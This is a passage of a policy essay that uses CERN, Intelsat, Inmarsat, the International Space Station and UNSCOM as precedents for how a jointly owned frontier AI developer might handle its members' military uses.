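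Opponents of exclusion think the Council gave up something valuable for very little. Jung (2024), in *Science needs cooperation, not exclusion*, points out that many Russian physicists signed petitions against the war, and that two years of sanctions had not stopped it. Altmann and colleagues add that CERN expelled nobody on political grounds during the Cold War. CERN had excluded a country only once before, Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, to carry out a binding decision of the UN Security Council. They also fear that embittered scientists will turn to military research.

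Jung's test is too demanding, because a ban on cooperation can be worthwhile if it denies an army useful skills, even if the war goes on. The point about the Security Council is stronger, because if CERN acts only on a UN mandate, no majority of members can use access to punish a rival. In this case, though, Russia's veto means that such a mandate would never have come. CERN's Council could at least let the agreement with Russia expire. The fusion project ITER can't do this because Russia is a full member and the project's rules don't allow anyone to expel a member, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*.

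### The argument at DESY

There is a related dispute at DESY, a national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg and one of CERN's closest partners. Its guiding principles commit it to peaceful, civilian research. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion on whether this restriction was still appropriate, and opponents of a change soon started a petition.

The directors had government support. A few months earlier, the German research ministry had called for more cooperation between civilian and military institutions, with funding to encourage it, and the EU was moving in the same direction. A German expert commission proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research where appropriate, so that each side could benefit from the other's discoveries. A joint committee of Germany's national academy and its main research funder objects to civil clauses for different reasons.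 It considers these clauses, which bar military research, too narrow for dual-use problems because they do not address harmful uses of civilian work, and it thinks some may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. More than 70 German universities and research institutions have a civil clause, but Bavaria banned them at its universities in 2024.

Alexander Glazov, a DESY physicist writing in the same collection as Ellis, argues that military work at DESY would restrict access to the laboratory, make it a target in the middle of a large city, and force staff who had chosen civilian science to leave or act against their beliefs. He also expects foreign partners to stop investing. His example is the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, for which Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs. But DESY has since banned joint publications with sanctioned Russian institutions,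 so its civil clause did not protect that partnership. Ellis thinks CERN could keep working with DESY if DESY did some military research behind a fence, though he fears the fence would change DESY irreversibly for the worse.

DESY's rule on military work is part of the laboratory's own guiding principles, so its directors could reconsider it. CERN's management cannot do the same, because changing Article II requires the consent of every member state.

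### What a frontier AI developer would lack

A general AI model has no equivalent of the reactor that Rabi left out, because civil and military users want the same skills. A jointly owned developer could follow his example only by building something more specialised. EFAI's planned models of the physical world and its tools for science are closer to an accelerator than anything in the four designs, although simulation also has military uses.

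CERN's practice of open publication would be even harder to copy. If the body published its weights, then, as at CERN, no member would need to ask for privileged access. But criminals and hostile states would get the model too, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues would keep the most dangerous models on the laboratory's own systems. A body that keeps its weights secret has something of military value that members can compete over. Publishing only the research papers would not prevent this, since a defence ministry would want the model itself. The body would also sell access to its machines, and a duty to publish like CERN's would not offset the advantage that access gives.

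CERN's members could accept a civil-only rule partly because those that wanted nuclear weapons, such as Britain and France, had national programmes to build them. Members of a pooled AI body could not count on having national programmes to fall back on under the training limits that Hausenloy and colleagues or Forethought propose, so they would give up much more by accepting a ban on military work. A pooled body could still adopt CERN's amendment rule, which would let any one member keep a civil-only clause in force, but a government that expects to need military AI later would then have good reason not to join.

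## Intelsat and Inmarsat: shared satellites used by armed forces

CERN could keep military work out partly because its machines are of little use to an army. Two later organisations, Intelsat and Inmarsat, sold satellite telephone links, which are useful to everyone, and armed forces used both. Intelsat linked countries, and Inmarsat linked ships to the shore. Intelsat's treaty barred military use of some of Intelsat's services but not its main one. Inmarsat's treaty required the organisation to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes" but did not define the phrase.

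### How Intelsat's members owned and ran it

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communication satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose a shared one, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's study of Intelsat. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital, earned a return on it and paid for what they used. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system, which achieved global coverage in 1969.

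Members' votes depended on how much they used the satellites, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, however many states joined. But for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed 12.5% of the votes besides its own, so it had to win over some of the Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, needed only 8.5% besides the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

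The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent treaty, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force in February 1973. It gave each state one vote in an assembly and kept weighted votes on a board of governors, where no governor could cast more than 40%. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting shares. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision that every other governor wanted. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would let the United States block such a decision on major questions.

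### What Intelsat's treaty said about military use

The treaty divides Intelsat's services into two classes. "Public telecommunications services" are those available to the public, such as telephony, telex, fax, data and television links, and leased circuits for any of these. Providing them across borders was Intelsat's prime objective, and the treaty has no military exception for them. "Specialized" services are all others that a satellite can provide, including radio navigation, weather observation and surveys of earth resources.

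The exception for military purposes applies only to the second class, specialised services. Article III(d) lets members use Intelsat's satellites for "specialized telecommunications services, either international or domestic, other than for military purposes". Article III(e) uses the same words to exclude military purposes from any separate satellites that Intelsat might supply for specialised services.

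The ban therefore applied to services whose purpose the members would be reviewing anyway. The assembly, in which each state had one vote, had to authorise specialised services at the planning stage by a two-thirds vote. A navy that wanted Intelsat to build it a navigation service would have had to explain the plan to all the members, but it needed no such approval for a telephone line. An army could even lease a circuit for its own use, and this still counted as a public service if the public could lease the same kind of circuit.

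A member's votes on the board came only from its use of public services. An army's calls therefore added to its country's voting power just as a bank's did.

The treaty also required a member that planned its own civil satellites to consult Intelsat first, partly because a rival system could harm Intelsat economically. But under Article XIV(g) the treaty "shall not apply" to separate facilities "solely for national security purposes", so a defence ministry could build satellites for that purpose without consulting Intelsat.

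Armed forces therefore used their own satellites for some communications and shared ones for routine traffic. Forethought notes that they set up separate satellite systems. They valued satellites partly because the links might keep working after a nuclear strike on ground stations, and it is hard to imagine a government trusting such communications to a system that dozens of states owned. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space*, writes that Intelsat's public service carried military communications, and that for all practical purposes nobody could tell government traffic from private traffic.

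Gantt, a Washington lawyer, concludes that the members did not mean to keep "non-aggressive" military traffic out of the public service, because they mentioned military purposes only for the specialised service. The wording supports his reading of what the treaty permits, but it is weaker evidence of what every member wanted. Some may have left military calls out of the text because a ban would have been impossible to apply. The agreement also does not contain the phrase "peaceful purposes", so Intelsat's practice can't settle what the phrase means in other treaties.

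### Inmarsat and its promise

Inmarsat began in 1979 with 28 member states, to improve communications at sea, especially distress and safety services. It had 79 by 1995, when its general counsel described it as a "curious public/private hybrid". Each state joined through an operator, which could be a ministry or a private telephone company. The operators financed and ran the system, bought satellite capacity at cost, and competed with each other to sell calls. Private owners held roughly 60% of the system. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995) is the main account of how Inmarsat applied its promise.

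As at Intelsat, each state had one vote in Inmarsat's assembly, while votes on the council that ran the business were weighted by investment, which was based on use. The council had 22 seats, 18 for the largest investors and four for regional representatives. Substantive decisions needed the support of a majority of the representatives, together holding at least two thirds of the votes. By 1995 more than 50,000 mobile terminals were in service, ranging from ship installations with a metre-wide antenna to sets that fitted in a briefcase.

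The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976) states in Article 3(3) that "The Organization shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes." Other articles make it less clear what this excludes. Article 7 opens the satellites to ships "of all nations" and forbids discrimination by nationality. The convention defines a ship as "a vessel of any type operating in the marine environment", which on its face includes warships. Article 3(3) also restricts the organisation rather than its users, so someone could argue that Inmarsat is still acting peacefully when it relays a navy's call to its headquarters.

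The drafters could have used a clearer phrase, since Intelsat's members had adopted "other than for military purposes" five years earlier. They chose their wording deliberately, as Gantt reports that the negotiators paid considerable attention to peaceful purposes. They probably preferred the vaguer phrase because it let states with different views sign the same text. Governments could exclude warships explicitly when they wanted to. IMSO's *SES Agreement* (2023) reproduces a side agreement on the use of Inmarsat terminals in ports and territorial seas, and Article 6 says that it does not apply to warships or other non-commercial government ships. The side agreement therefore neither permits nor bans calls from those ships.

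Like Intelsat, Inmarsat let its members build military satellites. Members had to notify Inmarsat of competing systems, but not of systems for national security.

### Two readings of "peaceful"

The disagreement about "peaceful" came from the Cold War debate on the use of space. The United States took the word to mean "non-aggressive", and the Soviet Union took it to mean "non-military", which would rule out any military activity. According to *The New Space Age*, a work on space law, the American reading has prevailed, so states may even place weapons in space if they don't use them aggressively.

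Gantt sets out the legal case for the American reading. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence, which a state can't exercise without keeping armed forces ready. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but in orbit around the Earth it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so reconnaissance satellites are lawful.

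One objection to reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" is that it makes the clause nearly redundant, since the Charter already forbids aggression. The treaty's article on the Moon also expressly permits military personnel to do scientific research there. That permission would hardly be needed if "peaceful" covered all non-aggressive military activity. But the Soviet Union flew military satellites too, so its practice didn't fit a strict reading of "peaceful" for space as a whole. For Inmarsat, Gantt says only that navies' use of the system "could suggest" a practice in line with the American view.

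### Inmarsat's own rule, and how it changed

According to Auckenthaler, Inmarsat at first took the clause to mean that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. This rule, which did not fully follow either reading, depended on what a ship was doing rather than who owned it. A warship on peacetime patrol could therefore make routine calls, while a merchant ship carrying troops to a war could make only humanitarian ones.

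By 1995 Inmarsat had relaxed the rule to allow use by peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces under the auspices of the UN Security Council, even if they were fighting to carry out their mission. The table shows how each reading applies to four kinds of non-emergency call, assuming the earlier rule otherwise stayed in place.

| Who is calling | "Non-military" | "Non-aggressive" | Inmarsat's earlier rule | Inmarsat's rule by 1995 |
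|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warship on a peacetime patrol | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A navy defending its country without a UN mandate | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| A force fighting under a UN mandate | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| An invading navy | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

As the second row shows, Inmarsat's position remained far from the American one. A state that fights off an invasion is using force lawfully, but Inmarsat's rule would have denied ordinary service to its navy as well as the invader's. The rule had a practical advantage, because Inmarsat didn't have to decide who started a war. The change in the 1990s kept that advantage by leaving the judgement to the Security Council.

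The British fleet in the 1982 Falklands War would have failed both versions of the rule. Britain claimed self-defence, and the Security Council had demanded an Argentine withdrawal but had not authorised Britain to use force. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's ships would have failed the earlier version but probably passed the later one, because the Council had authorised the coalition to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Someone could still dispute whether a force under American command acted under the Council's "auspices". Auckenthaler mentions neither war, and Gantt doesn't say which navies used Inmarsat or when, so their accounts don't establish how much either fleet relied on it or whether the Gulf War prompted the change in the rule.

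Auckenthaler writes of Inmarsat's change that "we now interpret" the clause differently, and mentions no vote. His only reference for the new reading is an article by Wolf von Noorden in the Journal of Space Law, which treats use by armed forces as "a question of treaty interpretation". By contrast, the member states insisted on an extraordinary session of the assembly in the same period over a commercial question, whether Inmarsat could create a separate company for satellite telephones.

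Interpreting the treaty was also much faster than amending it. Two thirds of the member states, holding two thirds of the investment, had to ratify an amendment. One on aircraft had taken four years, and another on land terminals was still pending after more than six. In defending the telephone company, Auckenthaler argues that the founders' early intentions should not override the political will of the current members. The same argument would support a new reading of "peaceful". CERN protects the wording of its ban on military work by requiring unanimity to change it, but a pooled AI body that copied this rule would still have to say who may reinterpret the wording of its own ban.

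### Who could enforce the clause

The assembly had to ensure that Inmarsat's activities were consistent with the convention and the UN Charter. The council set the conditions of access and approved the terminals, so it could have refused service to warships in general, but not to one country's ships because of their nationality. Member states had to make sure that their operators did not break the convention.

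Inmarsat's penalties were slow to take effect. The assembly could expel a state for breaking an obligation only if the breach impaired the organisation's effective operation, and no sooner than a year after Inmarsat received written notice. By comparison, the Falklands War lasted about ten weeks. An operator had three months to remedy a breach before the council could suspend its rights, and another three before it faced expulsion. Disputes between states about the convention went to arbitration only if both sides agreed. Intelsat's treaty had stricter terms, with no one-year wait and compulsory arbitration for legal disputes that the parties had not settled within a reasonable time.

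The people who would have applied these penalties had reasons not to. A few large operators could block a council decision, and Auckenthaler notes that no law required their representatives to put the organisation's interests first. The operators made their money by selling calls, including to navies, and one that turned a warship away might have lost that business to a competitor.

Gantt writes that, at Intelsat, the law of an operator's own country determined in the first instance what the operator could send. A government could therefore decide whether its own army's traffic was acceptable. Neither Gantt nor Auckenthaler reports that any ship, operator or state lost service over military use. It may still have happened, but Inmarsat's own general counsel would probably have mentioned a public expulsion when writing about the clause.

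### What an AI service can see

Intelsat could not enforce a rule about the purpose of a call because it sold capacity to anyone and could not see what the traffic was for. Inmarsat knew somewhat more because its terminals belonged to particular ships, and it could learn from the news whether a ship was at war. It could therefore apply a rule about the caller's situation, but its exception for humanitarian calls still depended on what the caller said the call was for.

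A satellite can relay an encrypted call as easily as an unencrypted one, but an AI model normally has to process the content of a request to answer it. A developer that runs its models on its own machines can keep that content, search it and refuse some requests automatically. A jointly owned developer could therefore enforce rules that Intelsat could not have enforced, such as one that let a defence ministry use the models to translate documents but not to choose targets.

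Inspection has limits beyond the difficulty of telling defenders from attackers. A ministry could divide a military task into harmless-looking parts or send it through a civilian contractor. It could also ask the body to use hardware that hides requests from the staff, and it would have a legitimate reason, since the staff come from other member states.

Intelsat's managers could truthfully say that they did not know which calls were military, but a pooled AI body that keeps logs would not have that excuse, because its staff could check. Members will ask what is in the logs, and a member that objects to another's war will want the body to act on what it finds. The staff would then need an agreed meaning of "peaceful", because they could learn from a log that an army used a model to plan an attack, but not whether the attack was lawful self-defence.

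Deferring to the Security Council, as Inmarsat did, would work badly for a body made up of the United States and its allies. Russia or China could veto the mandate that the body would need before helping a member at war. Its founders would be more likely to choose the "non-aggressive" reading, which would let each of them argue that its own operations qualify.

Intelsat's exemption for separate national-security systems would be even harder to apply to an AI developer. It did Intelsat little harm, because military satellites took some government traffic but left its civil business intact. If members had banned large training runs outside the pooled body, the same exemption would let any of them train a frontier model by calling it a defence project. Without the exemption, members' armed forces would depend on the shared service.

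Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, and armies now also buy from commercial operators. In Ukraine, private companies such as SpaceX, with its Starlink satellites, have met the armed forces' critical need for communications, according to VU Amsterdam. An army in that position depends on its supplier for much more than an occasional telephone line, and could be seriously harmed if the supplier refused service in the middle of a war.

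## The space station: a member claims a military right over a shared facility

Armed forces used Intelsat and Inmarsat without first agreeing with the other members on what they were entitled to. In 1986, while the International Space Station was still being planned, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use it for military purposes. The other partners then had to decide whether to stay in the project.

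President Reagan announced the station in January 1984 and invited friendly countries to join. Canada, Japan and the European states accepted in principle between April and June 1985 (Logsdon, *Together in Orbit*, 1998). Canada and Europe had already built hardware for the space shuttle, on terms the United States offered more or less as "take it or leave it". This time they wanted a more equal arrangement.

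The Defense Department had studied the plans in 1982 and 1983 and concluded that it did not need a crewed station, but it kept the option of using one. In March 1984 James Beggs, the head of NASA, wrote to the Secretary of State that the station would be open to any paying customer "for peaceful purposes", including the Defense Department, and that the partners understood this. *U.S. May Use Space Station for 'Star Wars'*, in the Los Angeles Times, later reported that NASA and State Department officials played down military uses when they talked to the partners. Each government could therefore interpret "peaceful" as it liked.

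### What each side feared

In December 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that his department might want to do research on the station after all. An unnamed defence official argued that the station would operate for 30 years or more and that defence and intelligence agencies might well find a use for it in that time. The press linked the change to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The United States postponed the next round of talks until it had a position that would deny the partners a veto over military use.

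The talks were already deadlocked, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Working together to soar far into space*, which warned that the Europeans might withdraw. The partners wanted to run the station by consensus, while NASA wanted the final say. The Defense Department intervened because a consensus rule would also have given the partners a say over military research.

The Europeans had a recent grievance over Spacelab, a laboratory that flew inside the shuttle and had cost them about $1 billion. According to the Italian research institute IAI, NASA told them in September 1986 that Spacelab would fly only three times in the next ten years instead of 15, because military flights now had priority. The European Space Agency (ESA) also had neutral members, for whom any connection with SDI was awkward.

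Japan's parliament had resolved in 1969 that the country's space activities should be exclusively peaceful, and the responsible minister had explained that this meant non-military. Canada was to supply equipment for the whole station, so it could not easily keep its contribution out of military work. Its science minister reportedly said Canada would leave if the United States carried out operational military activities on board.

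No partner insisted on a complete ban on military use. One Japanese official reportedly had no objection to "small" military research projects. ESA wanted the partners to decide by consensus, case by case, whether a proposed use was peaceful, but the Defense Department would not let as many as 14 governments review its plans. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide, and much less about whether the military could use the station at all.

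### From the pause to the signing

The talks stopped for about two months. On 3 February 1987 Reagan signed a confidential directive to the American negotiators, which has since been partly declassified as the CIA's *Guidance to the U.S. Delegation for Negotiations with Western Europe, Japan* (1987). He told them to secure the right to use the American parts of the station, and Canada's servicing equipment, for national security without the partners' consent. He also required that the United States be able to run the station alone if any or all of the partners withdrew.

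The State Department took a softer line in public, announcing that the partners had confirmed they would use the station "for peaceful purposes". But in the Los Angeles Times' *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*, a source close to the talks said that the United States still wanted to keep its options open for its own parts of the station. Both statements could be true only if "peaceful" use included some military research.

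The American drafts of that winter were one-sided. A partner could stop American military work in its own module, but not in an American one. The United States could also veto a partner's work in the partner's own module if that work affected American security or foreign policy. Marsh reports in *U.S., Europe Still Far Apart After Talks on Space Station* that after three days of talks in Paris, ESA's head of international programmes, Jean Arets, said he had seen "no evolution in the U.S. position".

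In a letter released at a House hearing in April, Weinberger told the Secretary of State that the United States must "be prepared to go forward alone" if cooperation required too many concessions. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), which reported the letter, put the planned contributions at $2 billion from ESA, $1 billion from Japan and $800 million from Canada. The United States was paying about three quarters of the total, which Marsh put at $14 billion to $16 billion, so the threat was credible. But NASA wanted to save the partnership, and the Defense Department accepted a compromise when Reagan seemed likely to side with NASA.

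The United States signed the agreements with Japan, Canada and nine European states on 29 September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*. The partners had originally planned to reach agreement by the summer of 1987. The military dispute explains only part of the delay of more than a year, because they were also arguing about management, legal jurisdiction and intellectual property. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland dropped out shortly before the signing, officially for financial reasons. Sweden and Switzerland later signed the 1998 agreement.

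### The settlement

A draft that the United States sent out in late April 1987 already contained most of the compromise. The negotiators kept the promise of peaceful use and added the words "in accordance with international law". They moved national security from the main text to a separate minute, under which each partner would judge whether the uses of its own parts were peaceful. The United States kept its right to military research but gave up the veto it had wanted over work in other partners' modules.

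The final version moved the rule on who decides into Article 9 of the agreement and replaced the minute with letters between the governments. The 1988 texts, including the memorandum between NASA and ESA (1988), describe a "permanently manned civil Space Station for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law", but none defines "peaceful".

In its letters to each partner, the United States said that it had the right to use its own elements, and resources from the station's infrastructure, for national security, and that it would decide whether such a use was allowed. The partners replied that this description of American rights was correct. The Europeans added that for their own elements they would follow ESA's founding convention, which commits the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes". The partners thus accepted that the United States could apply its own reading, but they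 did not have to adopt it themselves.

When Russia joined, the partners replaced the agreement but kept the rule. The 1998 text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Under Article 9(3)(b), the partner that provides an element "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". For an American military experiment, that decision would therefore belong to whichever partner provided the element being used. That partner may not use this power to stop another from using "resources derived from the Space Station infrastructure", such as electricity.

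| What the experiment uses | Who decides whether the use is peaceful |
|---|---|
| The American laboratory | The United States |
| American time in the European or Japanese laboratory | Europe or Japan |
| Shared power, or Canada's robotic equipment | The United States, and no partner can block it |

The last row was a problem for Canada because everything it put into orbit counted as infrastructure. Canada secured a clause requiring NASA to buy it out if the two sides could not resolve a disagreement and Canada wanted to leave. The clause let Canada recover its money but did not let it stop a military use while it remained a partner.

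The rule is much stricter for non-partners. Under Article 9(3)(a), a non-partner may use a laboratory only with the consensus of all the partners. A non-partner's army would therefore need every partner's agreement, while a partner's army needs only its own government's agreement if it stays in that partner's module.

The US Congress did not resolve the ambiguity either. In 1987 some House members tried to bar government departments from testing or deploying weapons on the station "or in contravention of" American law and treaties. A committee changed "or" to "if", so the clause would have banned only what was already illegal, and its sponsors dropped it. The law Congress passed repeated the treaty ban on weapons of mass destruction in space and required the station to be used "only for peaceful purposes", but again did not define the phrase.

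### What the military did with its right

The Defense Department had little immediate use for the right it had won. In March 1988 it gave Congress a list of 13 possible experiments, none of which it planned to carry out. Eight were nearly identical to experiments already approved for the shuttle. The department had no plans to test weapons but did not rule out some tests for SDI.

The planned station was also badly placed for spying. Its orbit would have kept it within 28.5 degrees of the equator, so it would never have passed over the Soviet Union. An Air Force study estimated that adequate security on board would cost about $1 billion. After Russia joined, the partners chose an orbit that reached farther from the equator, but satellites were still better suited to most military tasks.

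The station has hosted some military research. In 2009 the partners installed HICO, a camera that the US Naval Research Laboratory had built to study coastal waters, on the outside of the Japanese laboratory. Japan could have refused the camera under Article 9 if it had considered this use non-peaceful. The partners most feared weapons tests, but there appears to be no public record of any on the station, so they have apparently never had to apply the compromise to one.

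### Why separate modules made agreement possible

Gantt attributes the compromise to the way the partners own the station. They had no consensus on the meaning of "peaceful", so they let each owner decide for its own elements, none of which is jointly owned. Under Articles 5 and 6, each partner registers the elements it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them, and each element has a designated owner. Gantt places the dispute near the end of the negotiations, but it began in 1986, and the main idea of the compromise was in the April 1987 draft.

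This worked because a module has clear physical boundaries. Everyone can see whether an experiment is in the Japanese laboratory or the American one, and Japan can refuse an experiment in its own laboratory without limiting what the Americans do in theirs. A Japanese minister could truthfully tell parliament that Japan controlled what happened in its laboratory, regardless of what happened in the American one.

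The arrangement also has a serious weakness, because the partner that wants to use its own module for military purposes decides whether that use is peaceful. The others can complain but can't overrule it. ESA had wanted consensus to avoid this. But because the rule doesn't depend on a shared definition of "peaceful", it could survive the arrival of Russia, whose modules the other partners would have had even less hope of supervising.

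### Which parts of an AI developer could have one owner

A data centre is the closest equivalent to a station module. It stands in one country and can have a single owner, so a pooled AI body could let each host decide which uses to allow on its machines. This arrangement would suit EFAI fairly well, since its computing power is to come from members' public machines. The Netherlands, for instance, could refuse to run an AI model for an army on Dutch hardware.

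The refusal might have little practical effect, though. If the body also had a data centre in Texas, it could run the army's work there and move civil customers to the Dutch machines. The Dutch would then be freeing up capacity for the military work they had refused. If the model had been trained partly on their machines, they would also have helped to create it, and a later ban on military use in their data centre would not undo that.

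Adapted models are harder to separate. Suppose a navy fine-tunes the body's model on its own ship-tracking records. Developers can sometimes store the changes as a small add-on, which the navy could own and keep on its own computers, but the add-on is useless without the shared model. If the developers instead adjust all the weights, they produce a complete new model, but most of its abilities still come from the joint training. A rule that lets the navy's government decide how to use its adapted model would in effect let that government use the shared model for military purposes.

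The jointly trained weights cannot be divided up in this way. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to improve its predictions across all the data, so no group of numbers comes only from Japanese data or German chips, and most tasks draw on what the model has learned from many sources. To remove one member's contribution reliably, the body would generally have to retrain the model without it. Developers can train some parts separately and switch them off later, but those parts usually still depend on a common base.

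Forethought's proposal to split the encrypted weights among the founders doesn't solve this problem, because it divides control over access to the model but not the model itself. Japan can operate its laboratory under its own rules, but a founder with one share of the encrypted weights can't run part of the model under its own rules. It can only help unlock the whole model or refuse.

The body could create separate property by giving every member a full copy of the weights. Each government could then decide which uses of its own copy were peaceful, much as the station's partners do for their modules. But a member that objected to another's military use could not stop it, even on machines the objector had helped pay for.

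If the body keeps a single copy of the model, the members must either decide together which uses are peaceful or let each user decide for itself. ESA proposed deciding together, and the Defense Department rejected it. If each user decides for itself, every member is in Canada's position, because the others could use its contribution for military work without its consent. Canada could at least have sold its equipment to NASA and left. A member that left a pooled AI body might recover its money or its chips, but the model would retain what it learned with that member's help, and the remaining members' armies could keep using it.

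## UNSCOM: national intelligence services inside a United Nations inspection body

The US Defense Department made its demand over the space station openly, so the partners could bargain over it. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies collected information for their own government through the work of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), the body that was disarming Iraq. The accounts that came out in 1999 mention no request to the Security Council, which had created UNSCOM.

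The UN set up UNSCOM as part of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these weapons, ensure they were destroyed, and then monitor sites to keep Iraq from rebuilding its arsenal. It also helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deal with Iraq's nuclear programme. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, led UNSCOM until July 1997, when the Australian Richard Butler took over. Charles Duelfer, an American, was deputy to both.

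### What UNSCOM borrowed, and what the lenders gained

UNSCOM had about 120 staff and had spent close to $120 million by the end of 1996, according to the United Nations' description of the commission. Governments also lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice its cash spending. Most of its staff were on secondment from their governments, which continued to pay them.

UNSCOM had no satellites or intelligence section. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reports that the US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew, and that it also received American satellite photographs. Many governments sent intelligence and weapons experts to serve as inspectors, and the Russians included a senior KGB officer.

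These governments could gain access to Iraq through UNSCOM. In 1991 Iraq had agreed to let UNSCOM enter any site, move around without notice, take aerial photographs, install monitoring equipment and communicate freely by radio and satellite. An intelligence service was unlikely to get such rights on its own. An inspector on loan could also tell his own government what he had seen. A senior American official insisted in January 1999 that the people Washington sent had worked only for UNSCOM, but added that they were "of course" debriefed afterwards. Ekéus had faced this problem in his first year, when American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. He said that he "reacted very strongly" and stopped it.

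### From photographs to eavesdropping

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, an Iraqi general who had defected to Jordan, described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that hid them, the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, also guarded Saddam Hussein. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who listened in to find weapons would also learn how to find Saddam.

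Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, came up with the idea of listening in and asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners and recorders. Ekéus approved the first "special collection missions" in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. This account comes from a Washington Post report of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*. Ekéus told the Post that early in 1997 he had briefed some members of the Security Council and warned them that the search for weapons could also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. The briefing did not give them a vote on the missions.

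UNSCOM could record the signals but not decode them, so it became dependent on its helpers almost immediately. In September 1996 Ekéus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that the commission had not seen the data from any of the three missions so far.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with hidden automatic monitors, which sent the signals by satellite to its eavesdropping service, the National Security Agency (NSA). Washington would let only Butler and Duelfer see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA sent back partial ones and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect raw material at the NSA's headquarters. After that they still had to rely on Washington's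 assurance that they were getting everything relevant.

### The disclosures of 1999

UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe revealed the eavesdropping. The Post quoted advisers to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan as saying he was convinced that Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security (Gellman, 1999). But an official statement from Annan's office said he had no knowledge of the alleged activities. American officials confirmed the interception within two days.

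A more damaging story followed on 2 March. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from 1996 radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman (1999), American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. These communications had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. An American official said that his government had not wanted to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate".

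Ekéus and Butler were not told, although the CIA reportedly informed Duelfer so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Britain was not told either. In May 1997 GCHQ intercepted a message in which Iranians in Baghdad speculated that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices there. GCHQ asked the NSA for an explanation and, according to Gellman's sources, got none. Britain's exclusion matters for Forethought's design, which relies partly on existing trust among the Five Eyes.

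The evidence for the two operations differs a good deal in quality:

| Allegation | Support | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM inspectors intercepted Iraqi security forces' radio from 1996 | Ekéus and American officials confirmed it | Ekéus said that the UN controlled the operation |
| The United States ran the interception from March 1998 and kept part of the product | American officials confirmed it | They said that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work |
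| The intercepts helped to choose bombing targets in December 1998 | Press reports; American officials conceded that the material could give details of possible targets | The officials called its value slight or moderate |
| American agents hid antennas in the camera network | Unnamed officials and documents cited by Gellman | Ekéus doubted it; Washington would neither confirm nor deny it |

Ekéus's doubts about the antennas deserve some weight. The relay stations stood in the open, and he said that Iraqi technicians took them apart "all the time" and would have noticed anything odd. But he had a reason to hope that the story was wrong. News reports disagreed on even the basic facts of the March 1998 operation. Vest and Madsen (1999) point out that the New York Times reported that a single CIA spy went to Baghdad, while Time reported that several operatives from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence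 Agency went.

### What each party claimed

Ritter said that before March 1998 the UN ran the eavesdropping and his team would "dump" anything about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, according to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum. He accused Washington of then pressing Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intelligence collected. American officials said the reason for the change was that Iraqis might have caught inspectors with the equipment and harmed them. Both explanations could be true. Ritter had proposed the original scheme and lost access to the results under the new one, so he had an interest in presenting the first phase as proper. The officials said they had excluded him because of his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had passed secrets to Israel.

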